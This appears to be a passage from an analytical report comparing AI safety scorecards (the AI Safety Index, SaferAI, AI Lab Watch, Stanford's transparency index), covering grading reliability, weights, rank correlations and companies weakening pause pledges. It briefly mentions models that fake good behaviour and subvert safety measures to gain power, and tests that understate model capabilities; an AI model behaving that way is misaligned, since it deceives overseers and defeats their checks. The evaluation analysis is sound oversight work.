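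The link is so weak that Anthropic would still get a C overall and finish second if it deleted its framework and got a zero in that domain. Its B- for the framework means that its domain score was at least 2.7 and below 3.0. A zero would therefore lower its overall score by 0.45 to 0.5, from 2.66 to about 2.2, which is above Google DeepMind's 2.01.

Reviewers would surely also mark a company down for such a step in other domains. For example, the evidence sheet for Existential Safety records each company's pledges to pause development, so part of a framework can count twice. Still, a company could make its promises much less specific without visibly changing its overall grade. The domain grade is therefore the one to use for tracking specificity, preferably alongside the reviewers' comments.

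### Comparing the editions

In the first edition, in late 2024, a panel of seven graded six companies. In the second, in July 2025, Anthropic got a C+ overall and OpenAI a C, according to Mreža's *Ocjene sigurnosti umjetne inteligencije vodećih tvrtki*, a Croatian article on the Index. The third edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), came out that December. The third and fourth editions are the easiest to compare closely.

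| | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence up to | 8 November 2025 | 3 June 2026 |
| Companies | 8 | 9 (Mistral added) |
| Indicators | 35 | 37 (two added to Current Harms) |
| Reviewers | 8 | 7 (six of them in both panels) |
| Scale | A+ to F | A+ to F |

The grades were as follows:

| Company | Overall, Winter 2025 | Overall, Summer 2026 | Frameworks, Winter 2025 | Frameworks, Summer 2026 |
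|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.08) | C (2.01) | C+ | C |
| Meta | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) | F | D- |
| xAI | D (1.17) | F (0.65) | D+ | D |
| DeepSeek | D (1.02) | F (0.47) | F | F |
| Mistral | not graded | F (0.33) | not graded | F |

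The framework grades are the fairest to compare, because the four indicators and most of the panel stayed the same. OpenAI had not changed its framework since April 2025, so both panels graded the same version, and both gave it a C+. This is only weak evidence that the grades are reliable, because it comes from one company and the scale is coarse.

No company's framework grade moved by more than one step. The institute publishes domain results only as letters, and since the letters seem to round down, a one-step change could reflect a substantial shift in opinion or almost none. Alibaba Cloud's rise from F to D- is especially hard to interpret, because an F covers every score from 0 to just under 0.7. The direction of these changes is useful evidence when it fits how the text changed, but their size is not.

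Overall scores are riskier to compare. The two new indicators, on major safety incidents and military use, changed what reviewers were grading in Current Harms. An overall score can also stay almost the same when the domain grades change. Anthropic's overall score changed by 0.01, but its letter grade changed in all six domains. It fell two steps in Risk Assessment and one in Information Sharing, and rose one step in each of the other four. OpenAI's overall grade has gone from C to C+ and back to C in three editions, and at least the second change was trivial.

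xAI's fall of 0.52 points is harder to attribute to noise, but it has little to do with the company's framework, whose grade fell by one step. xAI dropped from C to D in Information Sharing, where one of the ten indicators is whether a company answered the institute's survey. xAI failed to answer it for the first time since the first edition. It also dropped from D to F in Governance and Accountability. Lower in the table, ranks exaggerate changes in score. Meta climbed from sixth to fourth, but it had been only 0.07 points behind fourth place in December.

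Comparisons going back to 2024 are even weaker, because the set of companies was different and a small panel that chooses its own weights can shift its standards when its members change. The early editions are good evidence of which companies were ahead at the time, but they can't show whether frameworks as a whole have become more specific since.

### Missing numbers and weaker pledges

The 2026 reviewers' comments were more informative than their grades. They again criticized the companies' thresholds. The Future of Life Institute reports that these are still rarely quantitative, which leaves the public little chance to see what evidence would trigger stronger safeguards. It advises Anthropic to replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to make theirs measurable. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had received much the same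 advice seven months earlier.

Meta sorts models partly by their scores on hacking tests, but a reviewer objected that it had not disclosed its thresholds. For chemical and biological weapons, Meta's framework gives no performance threshold.

xAI had the opposite problem. Its framework set numerical limits for biological and chemical misuse and for loss of control, so on a simple count of quantified thresholds it would have done well. Reviewers gave it a D. The framework named nobody with the authority to decide on a release and didn't connect a breached threshold to any particular safeguard, which led the institute to call the thresholds "effectively non-binding". In effect, xAI had published the first half of a conditional commitment and left out the second. It allowed itself to deploy a model anyway if the expected benefits outweighed the risks that a benchmark had identified.

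Authority was a weak point for the other companies too. Reviewers criticised OpenAI for letting its leadership override the internal group that advises on safety. They couldn't tell which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of the executives, and they found that Meta's framework gave its board no power over deployment decisions. These are failures of specificity as much as of governance, because an outsider can't check whether the right person approved a release if the document never says who that is.

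The sharpest criticism concerned promises to stop. The institute's staff traced how four companies had changed them:

| Company | Earlier position | Later position |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | "would put on hold" deployment or development | First "may" put it on hold, then no commitment |
| Meta | Stop development at the critical risk level | Develop with mitigations |
| OpenAI | Deploy only models rated "medium" risk or below after safeguards | Halt development at the critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards, but possibly relax requirements if a competitor releases a risky model without them |
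| Anthropic | Pause if safety measures fall behind | Delay only while it believes it has a significant lead |

Google DeepMind's case is the clearest, because the company first weakened its promise and then removed it. Meta's is nearly as clear, because the company also replaced "do not release" with "deploy with mitigations" at the next level down. The two OpenAI passages are harder to compare, since the earlier one limits deployment and the later one limits development. The real loosening is the marginal-risk clause, but OpenAI added it in April 2025, before the previous edition of the Index.

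Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, put the change more bluntly on the Future of Life Institute's web page. He said companies had once promised to release systems only with suitable safety measures and were now planning to release them even if doing so was demonstrably unsafe. That goes further than the documents do, because a company that drops a promise to stop may still stop.

Anthropic's framework grade rose from C+ to B-, even though one reviewer wrote that the company's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". (The report's summary attributes this comment to "reviewers".) The most likely explanation is that the new documents also contained improvements. Anthropic promised a third-party review of its compliance about once a year, and outside review of some of its risk reports. Reviewers also found its definitions, risk tiers and descriptions of threats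 the most detailed of any company's. A single grade for the whole framework can't show both that the company became more specific about procedure and that it weakened its most important promise.

### Judgement without a rubric

One reason to use experts is that the parts of a framework depend on each other. Under a rubric with fixed weights, a company gets credit for a threshold even if another page makes it optional. An experienced reader can notice the connection and mark down the whole document, as seems to have happened with xAI. Experts can also respond to new developments, such as several companies abandoning pause pledges in quick succession, without waiting for the criteria to be redesigned.

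Some reviewers may have thought Anthropic's lost pledge outweighed everything else, and others may have barely counted it. Outsiders can't tell, because the institute keeps individual grades confidential and publishes only an average and a few anonymous comments. They also can't calculate an agreement statistic such as Krippendorff's alpha or find out how many people graded the domain. By contrast, SaferAI publishes every mark with its reasons, so a careful reader can find any contradictions in its appendix.

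Confidentiality is reasonable, since academics may grade more frankly if companies can't trace a bad mark to them. But it also makes it impossible to see whether reviewers' general opinions of the industry affect their grades. The institute says it chose panel members for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, but some hold strong views. David Krueger, for example, calls the companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous". He may well be right, and a strong opinion doesn't make a grade wrong. But a panel with different opinions might judge the same framework differently, and readers can't estimate by how much.

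The Future of Life Institute acknowledges several other limits. Companies control most of what the public can see, so poor disclosure and poor practice can look the same. Staff can't verify what companies tell them and have to assume that official reports are truthful. They also say that letting experts choose their own weights can make grades less consistent. Unverified claims are less of a problem for frameworks, because their text is public, but they still matter when reviewers give credit for things outside the text. The panel's knowledge of Z.ai's safety team, for example, came from the company's own survey answers.

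Mistral, the lowest-ranked company, told AFP that the Index's framework didn't suit its approach to developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral releases models that users can download and modify. The objection has some force, because many standard safeguards assume that a developer can monitor or withdraw a model, which it can't do once people have copies. But the objection doesn't explain Mistral's F for frameworks, since Meta's framework covers downloadable models and requires safeguards that still work after users retrain the models. Mistral also hadn't yet published the framework it had promised. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said that his staff had contacted the company "many, many times" about the survey without a response.

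The institute could resolve much of the doubt about its panel, without identifying anyone, by publishing the number of graders and the highest and lowest grade for each company in each domain. Readers could then see whether the graders broadly agreed on Anthropic's B- or whether it was the average of widely different grades.

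## AI Lab Watch: one researcher's checklist of actions

Zach Stein-Perlman, a researcher who follows AI companies, launched AI Lab Watch in April 2024, with no organisation or funding behind it, and rebuilt it in May 2025. He listed actions he thought the companies should take, looked for public evidence that they were taking them, and gave each company a percentage score. He graded alone, so there were no other graders to disagree with him.

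The rebuilt version, AI Lab Watch (2025), covers seven companies and is current as of 13 July 2025. It grades companies' conduct more than their wording. Stein-Perlman also kept a page listing companies' promises, but he said in his May 2024 post *AI companies' commitments* that the page wasn't connected to the scorecard.

### Seven categories and their weights

The scorecard groups its criteria into seven categories:

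| Category | Weight | What a company should do |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | Test whether its models have dangerous capabilities, or how close they are |
| Scheming risk prevention | 21% | Prepare for models that fake good behaviour and subvert safety measures to gain power |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | Do and publish research on extreme risks, and help outside researchers |
| Misuse prevention | 12% | Prepare to stop customers from using its models to cause a catastrophe |
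| Prep for extreme security | 12% | Prepare to protect its models and code from the world's most capable hackers |
| Risk info sharing | 8% | Share information on incidents, risks and capabilities |
| Planning | 6% | Plan for dangerous capabilities arriving soon and safety being hard |

Readers could click on any cell of the table below for details about the company.

| Category | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Meta | xAI | Microsoft | DeepSeek |
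|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 44% | 29% | 32% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Scheming | 3% | 8% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Research | 68% | 56% | 37% | 28% | 0% | 15% | 8% |
| Misuse | 12% | 4% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Security | 3% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Info sharing | 35% | 13% | 32% | 0% | 28% | 0% | 0% |
| Planning | 14% | 26% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| **Overall** | 27% | 21% | 17% | 5% | 3% | 3% | 1% |

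xAI's 1% for risk assessment is the easiest cell to follow from evidence to score. The category asks for tests of dangerous capabilities. In *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals*, from May 2025, Stein-Perlman noted that xAI ran no such tests and had only said that it planned to at some point. It had also promised in February to update its policy within three months, and hadn't done so. A score of 1% fits that record, and it added about a quarter of a point to xAI's total (1% × 27%). A stated intention to test one day was worth almost nothing.

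The overall score is a weighted average. For Anthropic:

(27 × 44 + 21 × 3 + 14 × 68 + 12 × 12 + 12 × 3 + 8 × 35 + 6 × 14) ÷ 100 ≈ 27.5

Risk assessment and safety research supply 21.4 of those 27.5 points. The scorecard is far from a measure of specificity, because a company can earn research points for excellent papers even if its framework is full of "may" and "as appropriate".

SaferAI and Stein-Perlman also judged security differently. According to Reletter's *AI Lab Watch*, a listing of Stein-Perlman's newsletter, he found that companies' published policies planned only for the third or fourth of RAND's five security levels, even for powerful AI. He thought this was far too weak. SaferAI gave Google DeepMind its top mark for numerical containment thresholds because the company used those levels, but Stein-Perlman gave it 5% for security. SaferAI was grading whether the company had stated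 how strong its security must be, while Stein-Perlman was grading its preparation for the strongest attackers.

He weighted each category by how important he thought it currently was for safety and how much the criteria could reveal. He called the weights, and the scores on particular criteria, "largely judgment calls". The weights have little effect on the ranking, so a reader who doubts it would learn more from checking the individual scores. If all seven categories counted equally, Anthropic would get 26%, Google DeepMind 20% and OpenAI 15%, and the order would change only in that Meta and xAI would tie. Google DeepMind beats Anthropic on scheming, security and planning, but those three categories would need nearly three-quarters of the total weight, instead of 39%, for it to rank first.

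### What could 37% mean?

When Stein-Perlman announced the rebuilt site in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* (2025), he wrote that he didn't "feel great about the numbers" and mostly saw the scorecard as a collection of information. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works at Anthropic, asked why the website then had so many numbers. Stein-Perlman replied that they were much better than nothing and better than any existing substitute. He didn't know a good way to make them less prominent without losing their value, and thought a more cautious presentation would leave out real information.

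Oliver Habryka, who had worked on the site's design, defended the numbers as a guide to the contents. He said they let readers go straight to the places where companies differed most or where a score was unusually high or low, instead of facing a huge amount of prose.

Another reader, Anders Lindström, liked the breakdown but called it silly to base a score on guesswork. When others disagreed, he asked what a score of 100%, 50% or 37% would mean, and nobody in the thread answered him.

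OpenAI scored 37% for boosting safety research that July, a weighted average of Stein-Perlman's scores on the criteria in that category. The figure is neither the probability that OpenAI's models are safe nor the share of tasks the company had completed. A score of 100% would mean that, in his view, OpenAI was doing everything on a list he describes as incomplete. SaferAI's scores are easier to dispute, because a reader can argue from its written definitions that a company should have received 50% instead of 25%.

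Comparing companies within a row is easier to defend than comparing scores between rows. OpenAI's 37% for research is well below Anthropic's 68%, and the same person asked the same questions of both companies. But Anthropic's 3% on scheming may be due as much to a more demanding list of actions as to worse conduct. The overall percentage, which people are most likely to repeat, is the hardest to defend because it averages across all the rows, and Habryka's argument for a table of scores doesn't really justify a total.

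### Two versions and no trend

The site's 2024 and 2025 scores are not directly comparable because Stein-Perlman redid the content from scratch in May 2025.

The first version had categories for deployment, training and internal governance, none of which appear in the 2025 version. A company could earn points under internal governance for its whistleblower policy, for example, so its total could have fallen between the two versions even if it had changed nothing. Critics had also complained that the first version gave too many points for voluntary pledges that companies could easily break. Changing how much credit pledges earned would also change scores, with the largest effect on the companies that had made the most pledges.

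A category's weight depends on its current importance, so the weights should change as the technology does. If Stein-Perlman had decided in 2026 that model theft was now the most urgent danger, every company with poor security would have scored lower, even if its security hadn't worsened. Changing the weights is sensible for a checklist of what companies should do next, but it makes scores hard to compare across years. As with SaferAI's change of method, only re-scoring 2024 under the 2025 rules could show a trend.

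### AI Safety Claims: does the conclusion follow?

On the day he announced the new scorecard, Stein-Perlman also announced a companion site, AI Safety Claims Analysis. When a company tests whether a model is dangerous, it typically publishes the results in a model card and concludes that the model is safe to release. The site examined whether the results supported that conclusion.

AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, from June 2025, summarises the researcher's findings. One of its examples is OpenAI's o3. OpenAI said its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, which would cross its High threshold. OpenAI was therefore claiming that they had not crossed it yet.

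The published evidence was four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. On the first, o3 did so well that OpenAI described the test as nearing saturation, meaning that it was becoming too easy to show differences between strong models. On the other three, o3 matched or substantially outperformed human experts.

OpenAI's "not yet" doesn't follow from those results alone. OpenAI didn't explain how a test score translates into help for a novice, or what score would have changed its mind. Stein-Perlman concluded that the results seemed to point towards dangerous capabilities and certainly didn't rule them out.

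OpenAI may still have been right, because a model that answers questions better than an expert may not be able to get a beginner through months of laboratory work. A company could base a good argument on that difference, but it would have to spell the argument out.

This is a different test from specificity. OpenAI's report had numbers, a human baseline and named tests, and more precise numbers would not have fixed its problem. The two problems are related, though. OpenAI's High threshold rests on the vague word "meaningful", so there was no published threshold to compare o3's results against. Google DeepMind's reports had a similar gap. The company's results on hacking tests were low enough to suggest that its models were not dangerous, but it didn't say what result would have led it to conclude that they were.

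Stein-Perlman's second complaint was that companies didn't try hard enough to draw out their models' abilities. Anthropic tested Claude 3.6 Sonnet on part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and reported a score of 21%. METR had already got 51% from the same model on the same tasks. Anthropic said that differences in infrastructure meant the scores weren't directly comparable, so poor elicitation may not explain the whole gap. Still, if a framework had set a threshold of 50%, the model would have crossed it in METR's test but not in Anthropic's.

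The number of attempts can matter just as much. If a model solves a task in 10% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, its chance of solving it at least once in ten is:

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

Google DeepMind's score on its only test of AI research ability rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when the company recalculated the result to allow several attempts. Neither figure is wrong, but if a threshold doesn't specify the number of attempts, the developer can choose which figure to compare with it.

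Stein-Perlman admitted cherry-picking his examples of poor elicitation, because companies published too little for a systematic study. He set a fairly forgiving standard in *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* (2024), accepting easy tests and weak elicitation as long as the developer would be testing properly by the time a model became dangerous.

A reviewer quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) shared his complaint about missing reasoning, saying that the reasoning linking a test to the risk "is usually absent". Some readers of *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* pushed back on the forum LessWrong. One asked who decides what counts as a good test. Another thought Anthropic's very high thresholds were defensible, because current tests require little long-term memory or continual learning and so overstate what a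 model can do in practice. This is a real reason not to read expert-level scores as proof of danger. Even this reader thought it was a problem that Anthropic wasn't open about its reasoning.

AI Lab Watch's *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* reported that by late August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had all started saying that their most powerful models might have dangerous biological capabilities. Their case for safety now depended on filters that block harmful answers and security that stops extremists from stealing the models. Stein-Perlman had tentatively planned to extend the companion site to cover safeguards.

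### When the only grader leaves

Stein-Perlman stopped the following month. The last issue of his newsletter came out in September 2025, and Reletter listed nothing newer in June 2026. His forum profile now says he is researching donation opportunities and lists the site under "Previously". The July 2025 scores therefore don't cover any model or framework released since.

Nobody appears to have taken over the scorecard, although the AI Safety Index has used its tracking of safety research. Others do related work. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, runs a dashboard called Watchtower that tracks changes to companies' safety policies and violations of them. Its *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* argues that OpenAI's own framework should have triggered safeguards against misalignment when the company released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. The closest work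 to AI Safety Claims is *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), which compares companies' reports on chemical and biological tests with a reporting standard called STREAM. The comparison covers one kind of danger and is mainly about how openly companies report their tests.

Working alone let Stein-Perlman update the scorecard quickly. When OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent in July 2025, he read the system card and added a page about it within about a week, while the AI Safety Index comes out about every seven months. He also disclosed on the scorecard's front page that he worried about AI causing an existential catastrophe, which helps explain why scheming got 21% of the weight and present-day harms such as privacy violations had no category.

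The drawback was that nobody else filled the gaps in his knowledge. In 2024 he built a page of "integrity incidents", such as broken promises, and originally wanted it to compare the companies. In *New page*, he said he gave that up because he had little confidence in his high-level judgments on the subject. A reader wondered whether the section on Google DeepMind was short because the company behaved well or because he lived in the San Francisco Bay Area and heard more gossip about its rivals. In the discussion of *New page*, he replied that the section's length was meaningful, but conceded that his location and his circle's familiarity with Anthropic affected what he heard. He added that companies that say more in public create more opportunities to be caught out.

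The same blind spots could have affected the scorecard, and there is no second set of marks to check it against. A single grader can calculate an agreement statistic only by marking the same evidence twice. The Future of Life Institute can replace a reviewer and keep most of the panel, so some of its standards carry over. A successor to Stein-Perlman could copy his criteria and weights but not his sense of what deserves 44%. If Anthropic's score then rose to 50%, readers couldn't tell whether the company had improved or the new grader was more generous.

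## Where the scorecards agree, and what their trends show

SaferAI, the AI Safety Index and AI Lab Watch all graded Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI in 2025, so their grades can be roughly checked against each other.

| Company | SaferAI, December 2025 | Index overall, Winter 2025 | Index frameworks grade, Winter 2025 | AI Lab Watch, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 2.67 | C+ | 27% |
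| OpenAI | 33% | 2.31 | C+ | 17% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 2.08 | C+ | 21% |
| Meta | 21% | 1.10 | D+ | 5% |
| xAI | 16% | 1.17 | D+ | 3% |

Anthropic ranks first overall on all three scorecards, and neither Meta nor xAI reaches the top two on any of them. The rest of the order varies from one scorecard to another.

### How little five companies can establish

Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely two rankings match. It is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated. Between SaferAI's ranking and the Index's overall ranking, Meta's position differs by two places, and Google DeepMind's and xAI's by one each. The squares of those differences add up to 6, so for five companies:

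ρ = 1 − (6 × 6) ÷ (5 × (5² − 1)) = 0.7

This much agreement could arise by chance. Five companies can be ordered in 120 ways, and 14 of those orders match the Index's at least this well, so a random order would do as well about 12 percent of the time.

The correlation also depends on very small gaps between scores. SaferAI put Meta one point above Google DeepMind, and the Index's panel put xAI 0.07 grade points above Meta. If both pairs had swapped places, the correlation would have been 1. If OpenAI had instead overtaken Anthropic in SaferAI's ratings, where it was one point behind, the correlation would have been 0.6. Re-marking alone can move a SaferAI total by about a point, so the correlation could have been almost anywhere between 0.6 and 1 without any company changing its text.

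With the Index's July 2026 order in place of the December one, the correlation rises to 0.9, because Meta had overtaken xAI. Part of the reason is the company survey, which xAI had stopped answering. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Meta answered it for that edition, having skipped the previous one, and its Information Sharing grade rose from D- to D+. (SaferAI also updated its ratings in July 2026, so the 0.9 compares scores from different dates.)

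Even a perfect correlation between the scorecards wouldn't show that they measure specificity. A company with a large safety staff can write a longer framework, run more tests and publish more research, so it could do well on all three scorecards even if its promises were no more specific than other companies'.

### Meta and Google DeepMind

The scorecards disagree most about Meta. SaferAI scored Meta at 21% and Google DeepMind at 20%, while AI Lab Watch scored Meta at 5% and Google DeepMind at 21% (20% in the version that Stelling and colleagues cite).

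Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to what each scorecard covers. They grade explicit commitments in a single document, while the other two scorecards also count wider conduct, such as research and model cards. Meta's framework describes concrete threat scenarios, including a model that carries out a complete attack on a fully patched corporate network. It also commits Meta to designing new tests when experts identify new threats. Google DeepMind's framework relies more on discretionary language.

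AI Lab Watch's scores support this explanation. Google DeepMind led Meta by about 16 points. About 7.6 of those points came from risk assessment, where Stein-Perlman gave credit for tests the company had run, and 3.9 from safety research. SaferAI's graders could not count either. The two results are therefore compatible, because Google DeepMind had done much more than Meta even though Meta had promised slightly more on paper.

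Coverage doesn't explain the Index's result as well. In Winter 2025 the panel gave Google DeepMind's framework a C+ and Meta's a D+, using four headings taken from SaferAI. Some of that gap must come from how the graders judged the same text. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) credits Meta with "the only outcome-based thresholds" but objects that its trigger for mitigation is too high and that it's unclear who decides. SaferAI gives credit for a defined threshold even if it is too high, so Meta earned marks from SaferAI for a feature that the Index criticized. SaferAI's approach is better for measuring how specific a framework is, although the panel's is better for judging safety.

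### Shared evidence

The graders share some of their evidence, so their agreement means less than it would if each had gathered its own. The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence in its frameworks domain. In its Existential Safety domain, it adds newer papers and more companies to AI Lab Watch's record of safety research.

The overlap covers only about a fifth of the overall grade if reviewers weight indicators equally. Frameworks make up a sixth of the grade, and technical research is one of four indicators in another sixth. But reviewers grade specificity mainly in the frameworks domain, where the overlap is greatest. If SaferAI's staff overlooked a passage, an Index reviewer who relied on their evidence would miss it too, and both scorecards would contain the same mistake.

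In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute went beyond providing evidence and hosted tables of percentage marks for the five companies on SaferAI's numbered criteria, including *Risk Identification* (2025). A reviewer who looked at those tables before grading would have seen a mark for each criterion as well as the relevant quotations. The reviewer's grade could still be right, but it couldn't count as a second opinion independent of those marks.

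AI Lab Watch and SaferAI have less in common, since Stein-Perlman mostly graded different things. But Stelling and colleagues cite his site for the finding that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the thresholds for hacking ability in the company's draft framework, and that the final framework, published that August, omitted the draft's capability thresholds.

### Scope, measurement and weight

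Investors have a similar problem with ESG ratings, which score companies on their environmental, social and governance record. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared the ratings six agencies gave 924 firms. Correlations between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, while credit ratings from different agencies correlate at 0.99. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.55, too low even for tentative conclusions.

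To find out why, they sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories and averaged each agency's indicators within each category. They then estimated the weights that best reproduced each agency's overall ratings. This let them divide the disagreement into three parts, all of which have counterparts among the AI scorecards:

| Source of disagreement | Share in ESG ratings | ESG example | AI example |
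|---|---|---|---|
| Scope: graders cover different subjects | 38% | Only one agency counts lobbying | AI Lab Watch counts research and SaferAI doesn't |
| Measurement: graders assess the same subject differently | 56% | One judges labour practices by staff turnover, another by court cases | SaferAI credits a defined threshold and the Index's panel objects to its level |
| Weight: graders differ on how much a subject matters | 6% | Labour practices count for more than lobbying | Safety research is worth 14% in AI Lab Watch and about 8% in the Index, if reviewers weight indicators equally |

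Nobody can repeat this calculation for the AI scorecards, because five companies are far too few to estimate the weights and the Index's reviewers don't disclose theirs. The ESG percentages aren't a safe substitute, since the three AI scorecards differ in scope by design and scope may account for more of their disagreement. Still, the small share of ESG disagreement due to weights is consistent with AI Lab Watch, where weighting every category equally barely changes the order of the companies. Critics would probably achieve more by arguing about what deserves a good mark than by arguing about weights.

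Berg and colleagues also found a "rater effect", or halo effect: a firm that did well with an agency in one category tended to do well with the same agency in the others. After they controlled for firm and category, this effect explained 15 percent of the variation in category scores. In the Winter 2025 Index, Anthropic had the best score in every domain. This could be a halo effect, or Anthropic could have been ahead in every domain, and outsiders can't tell which without the individual grades.

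None of this is a reason to merge the scorecards. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose standardising ESG ratings because doing so would "set in stone an imperfect measure" that firms could manipulate, and they argue that noisy ratings still contain useful information. Disagreement over Meta has also been informative, because it pointed to the difference between what a company promises and what it does.

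### Four reasons a score can change

A company's score can change between editions because the company rewrote its document or behaved differently, or because the graders changed their method or judged the same evidence differently. Only a rewrite can change how specific the document is.

| Change | Main reason | Evidence about specificity |
|---|---|---|
| SaferAI lowers Anthropic and Google DeepMind, October 2024 to July 2025 | Method, with some document changes | Weak |
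| SaferAI lowers xAI by two points, July to December 2025 | Document, possibly graders | Some, if read with the text |
| SaferAI lowers Meta by one point, July to December 2025 | Graders or method | None |
| AI Lab Watch's totals differ between 2024 and 2025 | Method | None |
| Anthropic's framework grade in the Index rises from C+ to B-, December 2025 to July 2026 | Document | Mixed: more exact on procedure, weaker on pausing |
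| xAI falls below Meta in the Index, December 2025 to July 2026 | Largely conduct | Almost none |

Changes in how graders judge can be larger than the totals suggest. The July 2025 marks in the Future of Life Institute's *Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) cover the dimension that includes thresholds, and they allow a comparison with SaferAI's marks that December:

| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | Framework revised during SaferAI's study? |
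|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | No |
| OpenAI | 34% | 28% | No |
| Meta | 36% | 27% | No |
| Google DeepMind | 31% | 21% | Yes |
| xAI | 31% | 21% | Yes |

Google DeepMind and xAI each lost ten points after weakening the wording of their frameworks. The three companies that hadn't revised theirs also lost points, nearly seven on average. On this rough comparison, the new wording accounts for only about three of the ten points, and with so few companies even that could be chance.

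The graders or the criteria may have become stricter. In the July table, one criterion is whether the company has defined its risk tolerance for "most" risks. In the version that Stelling and colleagues published, the criterion covers all risks. Meta's mark on it fell from 90% to 75%. Stelling and colleagues say they keep their method fixed so that outsiders can track progress, but a one-word change like this is enough to move a company down a level.

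Over longer periods the scorecards show opposite trends. In the Index's first edition, in late 2024, Anthropic got a D+ for its framework and Google DeepMind a D-, according to Tom's Guide's *Meta gets an F in first AI safety scorecard*. A year later both got a C+. SaferAI lowered its ratings of the same two companies during that year. But the institute had meanwhile cut its indicators from 42 to 35, and SaferAI had stopped giving credit for anything outside the framework, so neither trend is good evidence of whether the frameworks improved.

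Comparing the texts gives better evidence. Stelling and colleagues did this for the two frameworks that changed during their study, and listed the criteria on which each change lowered the score. xAI's February 2025 draft committed the company to having outside teams test its safeguards. The August version said only that xAI "may" give such teams unredacted versions of its publications. Google DeepMind had defined one of its thresholds as AI that speeds up AI research to, for example, twice the rate of 2020–2024. The new version refers to "historical rates", without a number or a period. The company also replaced a list of what it would monitor after release, including misuse incidents and further test results, with the phrase "post-market monitoring".

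These passages support only the limited claim that two developers became less specific about particular commitments in 2025. Google DeepMind's total score stayed at 20% throughout, so the total alone would not have revealed the change. The company also broadened its framework, adding sections on manipulation, misalignment and models used inside the company. A framework can cover more dangers in less detail, and an overall score averages the gain in breadth with the loss of detail.

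### Designs for more consistent grading

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes giving each framework several letter grades instead of one. Graders would grade it from A to F on seven criteria, using three indicators for each. They would judge separately whether the framework would keep risks acceptable if the company followed it, whether the company is likely to comply, and whether outsiders can understand what the commitments entail. The last criterion, called transparency, is close to specificity. Under this rubric, Meta could get a good grade for a clear threshold and a bad one for setting it too high.

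The rubric's letter grades may not be much more reliable than the Index's. A framework gets a C on a criterion if it leaves "notable" areas for improvement and a D if it leaves "major" ones, and careful graders could easily disagree about which grade applies. Alaga and colleagues acknowledge that scores could be inconsistent and the tiers hard to tell apart. They published only sample grades for unnamed frameworks, so the rubric's reliability is unknown.

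Alaga and colleagues' suggestions for using the rubric may matter more than the grades. They suggest a Delphi study, in which experts grade a framework on their own, discuss their reasons at a workshop and can then revise their grades. The discussion should catch misreadings, but agreement afterwards is weak evidence of reliability, because people may have deferred to the most confident speaker. Krippendorff's alpha should therefore be calculated from the grades given before the workshop. Alaga and colleagues also suggest audits, in which an outside body sees confidential documents and interviews staff. An auditor could check whether a company does what its framework says, which grading the text can't establish, however consistent the grades are.

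Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index uses yes-or-no questions instead of levels. Its third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their models, from training data to effects on the economy. Each indicator has a definition, notes on what would satisfy it and an example of a sufficient answer. Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* shows how this works for web crawlers, the programs that collect text from websites. Meta got the point because it had named its crawler and explained how websites could opt out, and a second scorer would only have to look for those two facts.

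This makes differences between companies easy to state. For example, Wan and colleagues reported that Anthropic disclosed everything that OpenAI disclosed except a reward scheme for reporting flaws in its AI and a policy on keeping and deleting data. Readers could not learn this from a C+ and a C. But a company that falls just short of the standard gets the same zero as one that discloses nothing, and graders still have to decide whether an answer is sufficient.

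Changes in method can also distort trends in yes-or-no scores. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025. In 2024 the Stanford team asked companies to submit reports, and the companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. In 2025 the team rewrote the indicators, added companies such as xAI and DeepSeek, and gathered the evidence itself for six companies. Wan and colleagues conclude that transparency has deteriorated, but the averages alone can't show how much of the fall is real. Changes in what individual companies disclose are more convincing evidence. AI21 Labs, for example, published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025.

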